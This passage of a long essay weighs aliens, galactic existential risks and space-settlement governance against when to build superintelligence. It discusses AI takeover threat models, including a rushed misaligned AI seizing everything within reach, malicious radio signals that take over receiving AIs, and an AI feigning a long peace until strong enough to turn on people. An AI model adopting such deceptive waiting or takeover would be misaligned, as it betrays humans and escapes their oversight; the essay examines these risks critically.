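Naudé repeats Hanson's estimate that humanity will meet an expanding civilisation in about 500 million years. On that timescale, it hardly matters whether people build superintelligence this decade or next century. But other kinds of encounter could come much sooner.

One possible threat is a hostile message. Naudé suggests that an alien AI could broadcast a "killer code", a program that takes over the computers of any civilisation that downloads it, or instructions for a bomb disguised as something useful. Its makers could have sent it long ago, so it might arrive at any time. Keeping radio silence would not protect a civilisation from a broadcast aimed at everyone.

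People could also defend against such a message by refusing to run the program or build the machine it describes. Everyone would have to refuse, though, since one careless laboratory might be enough for the attack to succeed. An AI could perhaps help to find and contain such messages, but a message could also take over the AI, so superintelligence is not obviously the best defence.

The other possibility is that an alien machine is already here. The astronomer Avi Loeb argues in *Scientific American*'s "How to Tell if Extraterrestrial Visitors Are Friend or Foe" that the first aliens we meet will probably be long-lived probes that can repair and replicate themselves, because these would spread most successfully. Most stars are billions of years older than the Sun, so such probes could have reached the habitable region around every star in the Milky Way by now. They would be too far from home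 to wait for orders, so they would need AI to guide them.

Loeb would begin by watching what information the visitors collect and how they respond to human actions. He would have governments coordinate through a body such as the United Nations so that the visitors do not receive mixed messages. People might eventually need their own AI to interpret the alien one, much as parents rely on their children to explain the internet. He concludes that reaching technological maturity is urgent and hopes that our AI will outsmart the visitors'.

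Nobody has confirmed an alien probe in the solar system, though the presence of one would make the matter urgent. Much of the work Loeb describes, such as tracking objects and looking for patterns in their behaviour, may need only capable AI well short of superintelligence. If a probe's makers were billions of years ahead of us, building superintelligence a few decades earlier might not help much. Loeb's closing thought, that the survivor may be whoever acts first, is at odds with his advice to watch carefully before acting.

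### Eventually or soon

Soares and Naudé agree that humanity should not give up superintelligence for good. They disagree about when to build it.

In 2022 Soares wanted to use one of the first powerful AIs for a limited task, stopping others from building dangerous ones. Humanity could then take as long as it needed to learn how to align AI with much broader goals. More recently, in *Why don’t you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, he and Yudkowsky want humanity to hold off on building superintelligence for the foreseeable future and greatly improve its understanding first. The reader who questioned the claim that humans would lose also suggested that a 500-year pause would make AI much safer, while humanity would lose only a tiny share of the resources it could reach. Bensinger agreed, explaining that the argument about aliens was against never building superintelligence,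 not against a 500-year delay.

The case for building AI sooner also assumes that an encounter is likely enough during the extra years a careful approach would take, and that having AI earlier would change the outcome. If technology has a ceiling, as Soares assumes, a civilisation that reaches it late can still meet much older ones as an equal, provided it gets there before the encounter. If there is no ceiling, a civilisation with a lead of hundreds of millions of years will stay far ahead however much humanity hurries. Hurrying therefore helps most if technology has a ceiling and the aliens arrive after a rushed superintelligence would be ready but before a careful one would.

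Finally, the rushed AI must actually protect people. Let *r* be the risk that a rushed superintelligence ends in existential catastrophe, *c* the smaller risk if people take their time, and *h* the chance that a hostile superintelligence arrives while they are doing so. To give the case for speed every advantage, suppose that people with an aligned superintelligence always survive the attack and people without one never do. Rushing then gives humanity a survival chance of 1 − *r*, and waiting gives it (1 − *h*)(1 − *c*). Rushing is safer only if

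*h* > (*r* − *c*) / (1 − *c*)

If a careful approach cuts the risk from 30 per cent to 10 per cent, the chance of an attack during the delay would have to be above 22 per cent to justify rushing. Even if the extra time cut the risk only to 29 per cent, the chance would still have to be above 1.4 per cent. The state risks that build up during a wait, such as nuclear war, also favour speed, but they exist whether or not aliens do.

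### When the defence is the danger

The main objection to hurrying to build AI is that it may cause the loss it is meant to prevent. People would still lose their future to a hostile superintelligence, but one built on Earth, and perhaps within decades. Even if it could defend its territory well against aliens, there would be no people left for it to protect.

A superintelligence built in a rush would also endanger other civilisations. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that most possible minds would not value variety, so it would probably use its head start to take over everything within reach. In Soares's 2023 parable, an AI burns humanity for fuel, spreads at close to the speed of light and rips apart the stars that young alien civilisations orbit. *Why don’t you care about the values of any entities* argues that people who welcome strange new minds need not welcome whatever AI comes first, since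 that AI might prevent any others from existing.

*Warning aliens about the dangerous AI we might create* proposes broadcasting a warning to other civilisations in case we build a misaligned AI that attacks them. It predicts that such an AI would spread fastest by radio, sending malicious signals that let it take over whoever receives them. Naudé fears the same kind of attack from aliens. The paper acknowledges that the warning is very unlikely to reach anybody, and sending it would break the radio silence that Naudé recommends.

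Naudé's reply to the objection is that a dangerous defence is better than none. If humanity has no advanced AI, an alien one may eventually destroy it, whereas with advanced AI people have "at least a small probability of survival".

That works as an argument against giving up AI for ever, if the chance of surviving without it is close to zero. It does not show that people should hurry, because a superintelligence built carefully in a few centuries would also offer a chance of survival, and probably a better one. On Soares's numbers, the reply may not even justify choosing a rushed AI over none. He gives humanity a 20 per cent chance of keeping control without superintelligence. A rushed AI with less than a 20 per cent chance of turning out well would be worse than having none, even if success made humanity perfectly safe from aliens. Rushing looks worse still given his view that a typical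 alien species would do more good with the universe than a misaligned AI, and that people might have hundreds of millions of years before any aliens arrived.

The existence of other civilisations can even be a reason for more caution. *Longtermist implications of aliens Space-Faring Civilizations* raises the possibility that it should change the priorities of people who care about the distant future. They now try to reduce existential risk in general, partly by making it more likely that humanity aligns its AI. They might instead concentrate on making sure that the AI is aligned if humanity does spread through space. If others would settle the same region anyway, human extinction would leave the stars there to them, whereas a misaligned AI sent out from Earth would take those stars from neighbours who might have used them better. Both outcomes are equally fatal for people on Earth, but the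 second could be much worse for the universe as a whole.

### Whether a common enemy would make AI safer

Hurrying to build AI would be less dangerous if the AI had its own reason to keep humans around. A contributor to LessWrong argued in 2026 that hostile aliens would give it one. Like people, it would want capable allies against them, and biological minds might have strengths that it lacks. Civilisations everywhere may build similar superintelligences, because the same laws of physics and computation apply to all of them. But evolution takes a different path on each planet, so an AI with human partners might be harder for an enemy to predict than an AI alone.

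The argument also relies on trust. Two kinds of mind that have long lived together without destroying each other have evidence of good faith that no newly arrived alien could quickly match. If either side tried to wipe out or enslave the other, it would lose that record for good. The contributor concludes that cooperation is the best strategy for both, even if they are unlikely to meet hostile aliens. But the contributor concedes that the argument fails for an AI that cares only about something arbitrary, such as paperclips, and makes no trade-offs to preserve itself.

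A superintelligence could make itself unpredictable by choosing some of its moves at random, and it could get biological variety from samples or experiments, so it wouldn't need to leave people free for either purpose. A long peace is good evidence that an AI is trustworthy only if the AI could have gained by breaking it, because an AI that was waiting until it was strong enough would have the same clean record. The AI would also weigh a small chance of needing allies in the distant future against everything it could gain by taking over the Earth now.

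*Why ASI might preserve its progenitors* makes a related argument that does not depend on humans being useful in a war. An AI that expects to meet other civilisations in a galaxy where trust is scarce might spare its makers to show that it is safe to deal with. It might also delay anything irreversible, including destroying humanity, until it knows more about who else is out there and what they expect of newcomers. The post presents this as a possible temporary reprieve, not a solution to alignment. The argument depends largely on whether those civilisations could find out how the AI had treated its makers. If they are more than 100 million light-years away, as Soares expects, they might have little evidence beyond the AI's own account.

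## The case for holding expansion back until it can be governed

People with an aligned superintelligence could probably send probes to other stars soon after building it. Some writers think they should wait, perhaps for thousands of years. One reason is that among enough independent settlements, one might eventually do something that destroys all the others. Another is that settlers could carry today's moral mistakes to places where nobody could correct them.

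### Disasters that would reach every settlement

The case for settling space first relies on disasters staying local. A nuclear war or a large asteroid threatens one planet, and an exploding star threatens a few neighbouring systems, so a civilisation can protect itself from both dangers by spreading. In *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future*, Jordan Stone (2025) looks for galactic existential risks, events that could destroy a civilisation however many star systems it occupies.

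One example is a self-replicating weapon. It would spread like any other self-replicating probe, but would also look for signs of technology and attack whatever it found, perhaps with powerful lasers. The science fiction writer Charles Stross observed that one civilisation could empty a galaxy by releasing one such machine. Whoever released it would probably die too, but Stone can imagine somebody doing so because they saw no other way to end suffering on an enormous scale.

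Vacuum decay is stranger. Physicists do not know whether empty space has the lowest energy possible. It may be like a ball resting in a hollow partway down a hillside, stable until something knocks it out. If one tiny region fell to a lower energy, it would pull its surroundings down too, creating a bubble that spread at the speed of light and destroyed all the matter it reached. Nobody would see it coming, because light from the bubble's edge would arrive at the same time as the edge itself.

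Calculations suggest that this is extremely unlikely to happen by itself, but Stone worries that an advanced civilisation could trigger it by concentrating enough energy in a small enough space.

Stone lists ten dangers and assumes that he has left out at least half of the real ones. His guesses for five of the ten are below.

| Threat | Chance that it is possible | Chance that it would end a galactic civilisation if it happened |
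|---|---|---|
| Self-replicating machines | 100% | 75% |
| Artificial superintelligence | 100% | 80% |
| Conflict with aliens | 75% | 90% |
| Vacuum decay | 50% | 100% |
| Strange matter, a hypothetical substance that converts ordinary matter on contact | 20% | 80% |

### How small chances add up

Suppose that each settled star system has a chance *p* per century of setting off a galactic disaster, by accident or on purpose. One system gets through a century safely with probability 1 − *p*. If the systems are independent, *N* of them all get through *t* centuries with probability (1 − *p*)^(*N t*). The chance of at least one disaster is therefore

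1 − (1 − *p*)^(*N t*)

If *p* is one in a trillion, a single system has a one in 100 billion chance of causing a disaster in ten centuries, which hardly anyone would worry about. With 100 billion systems, the chance of at least one disaster is about 10 per cent in the first century, 63 per cent after ten centuries and over 99 per cent after fifty. To keep that chance below 10 per cent for 100 million years, *p* would have to be about one in a billion billion.

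Toby Ord, commenting on Stone's essay, combined this danger with the protection settlements offer as backups. In his example, each planet has a 10 per cent chance per century of destroying itself and a one in a million chance of destroying every planet. Survivors can resettle the planets that fail, so humanity dies out only if all the planets fail in the same century or one destroys them all.

| Number of settled planets | Chance that all fail separately in a century | Chance that one destroys all | Total |
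|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.0001% | About 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 0.0002% | About 1% |
| 6 | 0.0001% | 0.0006% | 0.0007% |
| 1,000 | Practically zero | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 1 million | Practically zero | 63% | 63% |

Six planets is the safest number here. Ord chose the figures arbitrarily, but changing them has little effect on the best number of planets. If each planet's chance of destroying all the others were one in a trillion instead of one in a million, the safest number would rise only to twelve, because each extra planet cuts the risk that they all fail separately tenfold. Insurance is therefore a good reason to found several settlements, but not to fill the galaxy.

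An ordinary safety standard would fail under this model. *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, Milan Ćirković's reply to Torres, describes an "asteroid test", under which people may accept a human-made risk if it is smaller than the largest natural one. That natural risk is traditionally an asteroid impact that wipes out humanity, with a probability of about one in 100 million per year. This is about one in a million per century, the same as the chance in Ord's example that a planet destroys all the others. A planet only slightly safer than that would pass the test, yet among a million such planets, one would probably destroy the rest within a century.

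### What the calculation assumes

The formula treats every system in every century as an independent risk, although the laws of physics are presumably the same everywhere. If nothing can trigger vacuum decay, no number of attempts will succeed. Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that some technology could trigger it. The chance that this happens can then approach 30 per cent but never exceed it, however many systems there are and however long they last. Settlements might also behave alike. If copies of one cautious AI ran them all, they might all avoid the same dangerous experiment.

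The formula also does not account for defence. Stone originally thought attackers would win at the limits of technology, because it has always been easier to destroy than to build. Countries took thousands of years to develop, and nuclear weapons could destroy any of them within an hour. Lukas Finnveden, another commenter on the essay, thinks defence is more likely to have the advantage. A distant attacker has to focus a lot of energy on a very small target, and the defender can keep moving the target unpredictably. An advanced civilisation could also watch for hostile machines and destroy them before they multiplied.

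Vacuum decay would defeat any such defence. But Stone based his 50 per cent figure on a survey, and Finnveden points out that the same survey gave much lower odds that anyone could cause the decay deliberately. Stone replied that sufficiently advanced technology could bring about anything physics allows. Finnveden's counterexample shows that this is too strong. Physics can describe a black hole of 10^100 kilograms, but the observable universe contains only about 10^53 kilograms of matter to make one from.

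Finally, the formula keeps *p* constant. Suppose the risk from all systems together starts at 10 per cent per century and halves every century after that. The total risk over all future time is only about 19 per cent. Ord thinks such a steady decline might require humanity to make safety a permanent priority. The risk from each system would also have to fall faster than the number of systems grew. If the number of systems doubled every century while the risk from each one halved, the total risk per century would stay about the same, and disaster would again become almost certain over time.

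Stone has since become less confident. In a sequel to the essay, he says physics probably favours defenders, and he puts the chance that at least one galactic existential risk is real and deadly enough at between 20 and 70 per cent, "depending on the day". The guesses in his original list, if independent, would imply a chance above 99 per cent. The essay therefore does not establish that a galactic civilisation is almost certain to destroy itself. But the danger it identifies would be very hard to reverse, and physicists might be able to rule out some of the worst cases before anyone leaves. That is a good reason for some delay, though how much depends on what would be lost by waiting.

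### What a galactic government would have to do

Courts and police usually act after a crime, which would be useless against vacuum decay because nobody would be left to punish the culprit or benefit from the deterrent. *A nightwatchman on every probe*, by Forethought, a research organisation that studies how to prepare for advanced AI, therefore considers sending superintelligent monitors with the settlers. It calls it statistically inevitable that some system will go rogue among billions of galaxies whose cultures slowly drift apart.

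Stone sets out six requirements for a government that could prevent galactic disasters. It would have to:

- spread ahead of human civilisation, or at least along with it
- be impossible to overthrow, manipulate or avoid
- know every possible route to a galactic disaster or to astronomical amounts of suffering
- be able to observe any activity that might lead to either
- have the power to stop anyone from causing them
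- find emerging alien civilisations and either absorb them into the system or work with them.

The list includes suffering partly because it could give someone a motive to destroy everything. Stone remarks that the required knowledge, observation and power come close to describing God. No human institution could meet these requirements across billions of years and hundreds of millions of star systems, so he concludes that humanity may need a superintelligence before it leaves the solar system. He would ban interstellar travel until people understand the dangers and know how to govern a galaxy.

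The ban would have to start before the superintelligence exists, because someone might be able to launch a mission before then. A slow early ship would not necessarily ruin the plan, since faster ones could probably overtake it. But Stone would rather not rely on catching up with settlers and persuading them to accept a government they had left behind.

In his sequel, he looks for less demanding solutions. He argues that disaster becomes inevitable only if space contains many actors, they are powerful enough to cause it, and they develop independently. Removing any one of these conditions would greatly reduce the danger.

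Humanity could cap the resources each civilisation may own, which would work if triggering a disaster takes more energy than the cap allows. A stronger enforcer or an alliance of neighbours would have to uphold the cap. People could keep settlements from diverging by sending the same AI to every star and updating it from a central point, but an error there would spread everywhere. Advanced civilisations might also come to agree about morality by themselves, or at least agree not to risk destroying the universe.

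The remaining option is to have fewer independent civilisations. Machines could collect energy and materials without founding societies. Arb Research's *Governments might prefer bringing resources back to the Solar System* suggests that governments might choose this anyway. Ord proposed other kinds of limited settlement, such as virtual worlds whose inhabitants cannot affect anything outside them. These ideas weaken the case for a complete ban, because the danger comes from independent power rather than distance travelled. But somebody would still have to ensure that machines sent only to gather resources did not become, or build, something more capable.

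Stone does not choose among the plans. He expects a superintelligence to replace any plan people make now, and he thinks working on AI alignment is the most useful thing they can do about the problem today.

### War between settlements

Ordinary conflict might make expansion dangerous even if no single weapon could destroy a galaxy. In the journal *Futures* in 2018, Torres argued that settlers would evolve into many different species with their own cultures, political systems and religions. They might differ so much that they could not understand one another's intentions.

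Torres relies on the philosopher Thomas Hobbes, who held that people without a common ruler live in a state of war. Even those who want peace have to prepare for an attack, and their preparations frighten everyone else. On Earth a government can break this cycle by protecting everyone. Torres thinks no government could do this across interstellar distances, so civilisations would live in constant fear when they were not fighting. The resulting suffering could be great enough to make a smaller, Earthbound future preferable.

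As Stone recalls the argument, Daniel Deudney, whose book *Dark Skies* (2020) also warns against expansion, places the point of no return at a self-sustaining colony on Mars, much closer than another star. Such a colony would develop its own culture, and people on Earth could no longer control what it did. *We shouldn't colonize mars until we have a world government*, a dialogue on LessWrong, concludes that nobody should found colonies until a world government exists and has the technology to manage them, because the speed of light would otherwise permanently divide humanity into competing factions.

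Ćirković objects that Torres treats very different distances alike. Messages take minutes or hours to cross the solar system. Delays of years or decades between nearby stars would be comparable to those in ancient empires, especially if people lived much longer. Only delays of thousands of years or more would have some of the effects that Torres describes. This is a strong objection to extending the argument to Mars, at least on communication. Deudney's worry remains, because a colony an hour away by radio can still ignore an order.

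Ćirković also doubts that interstellar war would make sense. Defenders would know their own system, have their forces already in place and see an expedition coming from far away. If they were losing, they could destroy whatever the attackers wanted. Anyone seeking resources could go to one of billions of undefended stars. Religious or political movements could spread their ideas with far less effort by radio than by invasion.

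He calculates that a weapon that destroyed the Milky Way by scattering its stars would need the energy released by converting more than 3,000 Suns entirely into energy. Even with that much energy, it would take tens of millions of years. The calculation rules out only this kind of weapon. A self-replicating machine could kill everyone without moving the stars, and vacuum decay would need only a trigger.

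The two also disagree about what settlers would be like. Ćirković traces aggression, territorial behaviour and favouritism towards relatives to natural selection, and expects our descendants to lose these traits once they control their own development. He may be right about a single, well-run society, but among many societies competing for room, the selection for rapid expansion that Bostrom feared could begin again.

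Ćirković's broader complaint is that Torres is really arguing against diversity. Technology may produce equally varied minds on Earth, where they would live much closer together and could attack one another more easily. If diversity justified a ban on settlement, it would also justify repression on Earth. Ćirković is right that space is not the only source of this danger, but people on Earth can still negotiate quickly and change a failing policy, while a launch may be irreversible.

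### Mistakes nobody could correct

Expansion might spread moral mistakes across the galaxy even if it stayed peaceful. *The most important thing we'll ever do* points out that most societies have made terrible moral mistakes, including slavery, beating children and oppressing women, and that ours is probably making others. Later generations on Earth can correct such mistakes, but settlers who filled the galaxy with what they valued might copy one billions of times, perhaps in digital minds unable to object.

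This argument gets stronger if defence is easier than attack. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* explains that if star systems are easy to defend, whoever gets them first could in principle keep them for ever. Owners might trade or give some away, but the later distribution would still depend heavily on the first. And if one owner created suffering on an enormous scale, its neighbours might be unable to stop it. So a defender's advantage would help against Stone's self-replicating weapons, but it would also make it more important to get the first round of settlement right.

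In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*, the philosopher Will MacAskill estimates that events this century will settle about a third of the expected variation in how good the future turns out to be. He attributes most of that third to things other than human extinction or an AI takeover, so aligning AI would not by itself keep the future open.

A long reflection is meant to prevent such mistakes. Stocker's *Reflecting on the Long Reflection* quotes the Global Priorities Institute, a research centre at Oxford, which describes humanity spending perhaps tens of thousands of years working out what is ultimately valuable before making an irreversible decision such as spreading to the stars. In Ord's version, humanity first reduces existential risk to a very low level, then reflects, and only then tries to fulfil its potential. Ord suggests centuries or more for the reflection, while MacAskill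 has mentioned a million years.

AI could help people with the thinking. *The most important thing we'll ever do* proposes that superintelligent AI philosophers spend a long time on ethics, and that AI be given values that take moral uncertainty seriously. This is a reason to build AI before expanding, provided the AI helps people reason and does not simply lead them to its own conclusions.

*The Long (Self-)Correction* is more pessimistic about people. It argues that humans are too flawed to build powerful AI or other extremely powerful technologies yet, because they have no workable moral theory, are bad at long-term strategy and do not realise how incompetent they are. Correcting these flaws could take a long time and might fail. On this view, even an AI that sincerely helped us to think would not be enough, so humanity should delay both AI and expansion.

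### Proposals for governing deep space

Existing law barely addresses who may settle another star. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967, the main agreement in force, forbids countries to claim territory in space or to station weapons of mass destruction there. Its drafters were thinking about the Cold War and the Moon. It is still unclear how far the treaty limits private companies, and the United States takes a permissive view of companies extracting resources in space.

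MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, propose an international agreement not to send settlement probes beyond the solar system, at least temporarily or without widespread approval. Society could then use superintelligence to work out how to govern settlement before it began. They also propose restricting claims to resources in space, which might mean banning ownership outright or requiring approval from the United Nations. The rules could take effect only after a trigger, such as AI starting to improve itself very rapidly or the space economy reaching 1 per cent of the size of Earth's.

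Some advocates of delaying expansion think work on governing it should start now, since a treaty can take years to negotiate and may last for decades. They expected major new space agreements by about 2027. Decisions about asteroid mining could set precedents for interstellar expansion, even if the negotiators never discuss it.

In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better*, MacAskill suggests that any new space law or treaty could include a clause making travel beyond the solar system, or ownership of anything there, conditional on international agreement. Another version would allow only missions that inspectors had verified as scientific. Few governments currently care about the subject, so an advocate might get such a clause adopted with little resistance.

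He also wants important new laws to expire after perhaps 20 years unless legislators renew them. Thomas Jefferson similarly argued that every law should lapse after 19 years because one generation has no right to bind the next. The satellite organisation Intelsat began under interim agreements. Negotiations for permanent agreements opened five years later, and the permanent agreements took effect four years after that. Countries other than the United States were more willing to join because the first terms were temporary.

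Expiry dates suit the argument from moral error, which is a reason to keep options open, but they fit badly with Stone's government, which works only if nobody can ever escape it. A temporary ban on leaving could still come before a permanent government in space, but humanity would have to be confident in that government's design before letting it leave.

### The risk of a permanent tyranny

A government that nobody can overthrow will remain in power even if its rulers are cruel or its values turn out to be wrong. It could then cause the moral catastrophe that the delay was supposed to prevent. Ćirković thinks history should make people especially wary, because the worst atrocities have come from attempts to impose uniformity rather than from diversity. Stone acknowledges that his proposal sounds authoritarian and hopes a long reflection would find a way to reconcile it with freedom.

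Some of Stone's readers suggested limiting what the government can do. Aviel Parrack would give the power of enforcement to AI systems whose only duties are to prevent catastrophe and extreme suffering, leaving people otherwise free to live as they like. Jacob Watts imagined a network of monitors that deletes everything it records except evidence of a forbidden project. The network would have little power beyond alerting others. Stone replied that help might be light-years away, too far to arrive before someone triggered vacuum decay.

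Narrow duties would leave less room for abuse, but someone still has to define catastrophe and extreme suffering before departure. Too narrow a definition could leave victims unprotected, while a broad one might forbid things that later generations value. Parrack would let people amend the definitions as cultures change. But mistakes matter more if the definitions are hard to amend, and a determined faction could remove the protection if they are easy to amend.

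### Could the waiting ever end?

Robin Hanson (2021), in *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea*, opposes the proposal outright. He has also suggested that a wish to keep humanity united may be why our descendants never travel to other stars. A central government strong enough to stop every launch would lose control over anyone it allowed to leave, so it would have much the same reason to refuse after a thousand years as on the first day. Being confined to one star forever could itself count as an existential catastrophe, even if people were comfortable.

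An expiry date on the ban helps only if the people in power let it lapse, and people used to controlling everyone might always vote to renew it. A better safeguard might be to agree beforehand on what counts as enough understanding to leave, and to give the decision to people who do not benefit from the ban. But a sufficiently powerful government could ignore both rules.

*The long reflection as the great stagnation* warns that waiting could also do harm, because restrictions on physical progress could undermine rationality and moral progress. If moral insight depends partly on trying new ways of living, a society that forbids major changes while it reflects may have little to learn from. This objection is weaker against a ban on leaving the solar system, which would still allow a great deal of experiment inside it, than against a general halt to technology, which would allow very little.

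### Making everyone wait

All of these proposals need nearly universal compliance, because a single self-replicating probe could begin settling the galaxy. Whoever leaves first could also gain an enormous and lasting advantage, so every country has a reason to suspect the others of preparing to leave.

Secrecy would make the suspicion worse. *3 stages of competition for the long term future* describes how a country might pull ahead by building industry in space slowly and quietly until it reached a critical mass. Rivals who noticed late might have few options. In a comment on LessWrong, Stone considers a superpower that cannot reach the stars and wants to stop another from claiming them. It could threaten nuclear war, but the threat would not be believable, because carrying it out would mean destroying its own country over planets its leaders had never seen.

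Agreement may therefore be easiest while nobody is close to leaving. *Space governance*, a guide from the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, suggests that countries might find it easier to agree about distant questions than urgent ones, and settlement beyond the solar system is a distant question. MacAskill and Moorhouse make a related point about power after superintelligence. While neither the United States nor China knows which will win, each might prefer a guaranteed 20 per cent of the world's power and resources to a 20 per cent chance of having everything. Once one has won, it has much less reason to share.

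Someone would still have to enforce an early promise later. Inspectors could probably watch large launch sites and factories today, but an advanced industry spread across the solar system would be much harder to check. A superintelligence might be able to monitor such an industry, which is another reason for this group to want AI before expansion. But if there were several rival superintelligences, each side would have to trust the others' monitors as well as its own.

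Other civilisations, if they exist, would be outside any such agreement. Stone assumes in his original plan that there are none, because aliens could trigger vacuum decay whatever humanity did. In his sequel, he adds that a cautious civilisation that stayed small might have no influence over how others manage the danger, which would be a reason to expand sooner. Ćirković makes a similar argument against Torres: if expanding civilisations are bound to fight, a humanity that stays on Earth will be an easy target for them.

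More settlements would offer no protection from vacuum decay, but they might help against conquest if the conquerors arrived fairly soon. If the nearest aliens are more than 100 million light-years away, as Soares expects, delaying expansion by a few thousand years would barely change humanity's position when it met them, but a delay of tens of millions of years could leave it with far less territory and far fewer allies.

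## The case for building AI as a newcomer among older powers

Bostrom argues that other civilisations already bear on how people should build AI, because a cosmic host may have norms that a new superintelligence ought to respect. People who want to settle the stars, arm against rivals or wait for a government all treat other civilisations as something humanity might meet later. Bostrom's draft is written in bullet points, and he offers it as one consideration among many.

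### Who the older powers might be

Bostrom gives several reasons to think a cosmic host exists, any one of which would be enough. One is that if space is infinite and much the same everywhere, it contains infinitely many civilisations, some of them extremely advanced. They need not be near us. Bostrom thinks the observable universe may well contain no aliens, so our not seeing any does little to weaken his argument.

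Some theories of cosmic inflation, an extremely fast expansion just after the Big Bang, also predict a vast number of other universes. Or we may be living in a simulation, in which case at least one simulator exists. Gods would count as older powers too. Lincoln Cannon's *God the Cosmic Host and AI Creation* (2024) favors that reading and argues that it is incoherent to trust in a superhuman future for humanity while doubting that superhuman intelligence already exists.

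Together these possibilities make a host more likely, but they involve neighbours with very different power over us. A simulator could switch off our world at any time, while a civilisation far beyond the observable universe could never affect it.

### Influence without contact

A power can care about a place it does not control. Bostrom imagines parents who hope their child will take over the family farm. They could legally give the child an injection that would guarantee it, but they don't because they want the child to choose freely. A god or a simulator might hold back for similar reasons, and a distant civilisation might be too far away to intervene.

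A newcomer could still have some influence. Suppose an alien superintelligence and one built on Earth can each predict fairly well how the other will behave. The alien one wants nobody to create suffering minds near the Sun, and ours wants the aliens to preserve something that people value. Each adopts a policy of doing what the other wants if it predicts that the other has adopted the same policy. They never exchange a message or see the result. Philosophers call this acausal trade, because neither side causes the other to do anything.

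Bostrom (2014), in *Hail Mary, Value Porosity, and Utility Diversification*, worked out how such a trade might rescue a failed AI project. Programmers would give their AI a cheap second wish, that superintelligences elsewhere make some tiny object such as a particular one-megabyte file. He calls the object a cookie. If *U*₁ measures success at the AI's main goal and *U*₂ is the fraction of alien AIs that make the cookie, the AI tries to maximise roughly

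*U* = *U*₁ × (1 + 0.1 × *U*₂)

Suppose the main goal goes wrong, and the AI tries to turn 100 billion galaxies into paperclips. Getting the first 1 per cent of alien AIs to make cookies would raise *U* by 0.1 per cent, so the AI would give up to 100 million galaxies for it. Suppose also that the aliens capture only 1 per cent of that, that 1 per cent of them care about people, and that those give people 1 per cent of the weight in their decisions. Humanity would still get 100 galaxies. (Bostrom's own figures are ten times higher, apparently because of an arithmetic slip.) The plan assumes that programmers who got the main goal wrong installed the second one correctly, and that aliens could guess what the cookie was.

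General rules might be easier to reach than millions of separate bargains. In the 2024 draft, Bostrom suggests several ways such rules could arise. Civilisations might come to want the same things as they grow wiser, or find that only a few ways of organising an advanced society are stable. Powers that meet physically could develop customs as neighbours do. Enemies might both want an arbitrator strong enough to stop their war. But he accepts that the host's members might agree on nothing.

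### Why a newcomer might comply

The selfish reason for respecting cosmic norms is that powerful strangers may treat us according to how we behave. Bostrom also gives three moral reasons:

- Morality might partly consist of such norms, or of an idealised version of them.
- Newcomers may owe some deference even to rules they had no part in making. A guest follows the house rules, and an immigrant obeys mildly harmful laws even when nobody would notice a violation.
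- If moral truth is independent of what anyone wants, much wiser minds have probably come closer to it than one species with a troubled history.

A superintelligence that followed the norms would be what Bostrom calls a good cosmic citizen. It could still use some resources for its own purposes and have some say over the rules, but humanity would not decide how large that say was. The existing order might give one vote per civilisation, one per joule of energy, or more votes to older civilisations. Bostrom thinks it would be wrong to insist on whichever scheme favours us.

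### The first encounter might happen on Earth

Humanity can hardly take part in any of this at present, because people do not know what distant powers want and can change very little beyond Earth's surface. A superintelligence could work out what the norms probably are, understand the reasons for following them and act on them across a large region of space. Humanity's first dealings with another intelligence might therefore take place inside a computer on Earth, when an AI begins to model what others want and adjusts its plans accordingly.

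The kind of AI people build therefore matters more than whether they build it before expanding. Settling other stars first would not prepare anyone for an encounter that depends on reasoning, and ships launched afterwards would pursue the goals of whatever AI controlled them. Older powers might welcome a cooperative AI that expanded early, but they would not welcome a quarrelsome one whenever it set out.

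Bostrom sees some value in waiting. Much as in a long reflection, humanity could leave resources unused until it hears from the host or nearly matches the host's understanding. But he is wary of leaving every decision to wiser successors, because they may have less reason to cooperate. People who don't know whether they are weak or strong have a selfish reason to support norms that protect the weak. A superintelligence that discovered it was strong would lose that reason, so its builders may need to give it a moral commitment to those norms beforehand.

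He also suspects that the host wants us to build superintelligence, as long as it is reasonably cooperative. A fully host-aligned AI would pose little risk to the host because it would shut itself down if it concluded that the host would prefer it not to exist, though people relying on the AI may find this less reassuring.

### Does the date matter?

Bostrom separates three effects of delaying AI. The first is the passage of time itself, which he tentatively considers the least important because a century is negligible on an astronomical scale. Time matters more if the host cares about individuals alive today. About 60 million people die each year, and AI delayed by a few decades would come too late for many now living.

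The second is the chance that superintelligence never arrives. Bostrom thinks most delays would increase it, because a civilisation that waits might destroy itself or stagnate permanently. He worries particularly about stagnation, because AI well short of superintelligence could censor dissent automatically and detect people's private disagreement, which might let a regime last for ever. The decisive moment could pass unnoticed, since progress could continue for a long time afterwards.

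How a pause comes about therefore matters as much as how long it lasts. Bostrom compares two six-month pauses. In one, a developer with a year's lead works out how to build superintelligence and voluntarily stops to check its safety mechanisms. In the other, campaigners persuade world leaders to ban the running of any advanced AI model. The developer's pause will probably end on time, because competitors are catching up. The moratorium might last longer than planned, because opinion could harden in favor of the ban and the agencies that enforce it would gain power and a reason to extend it.

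The contrast is fair as far as it goes, but a voluntary pause is only practical for a developer with a long enough lead. If its rivals were three weeks behind, someone would overtake it during a six-month pause, perhaps a developer that had skipped the checks.

The third effect is on the AI's character, and Bostrom does not know whether delay would make it better or worse. More time might allow researchers to solve alignment, but if computing power keeps accumulating during the wait, the eventual jump to superintelligence might be more explosive and harder to control. It is also uncertain whether the host would prefer an AI aligned with humans. It might, because human wishes are fairly easy to satisfy. Most people would rather be sure of one galaxy than have a 1 per cent chance of a hundred, which makes them easy to bargain with. But if most of the host's members are misaligned AIs that all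 went wrong in the same way, they might prefer that our AI go wrong in that way too.

Bostrom's reasoning in the draft favours pauses that are sure to end over pauses that might not, but gives little guidance on whether to pause. If the relevant span is ten billion years, a century is one part in a hundred million. A one-in-a-million rise in the chance of never building superintelligence would then matter a hundred times as much as a century's delay, but a one-in-a-million rise in the chance of building a good one would count just as much in favour of delay. Bostrom leaves open how delay would affect the superintelligence's character. Mindplex's *Nick Bostrom on superintelligent AI and the cosmic host* (2024) therefore goes further than the argument supports when it takes the draft as a sign that he is increasingly in favour of building superintelligence fast. Bostrom's 2026 paper on the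 timing of superintelligence sets these cosmic questions aside as "arcane".

### Could anyone find out what the norms are?

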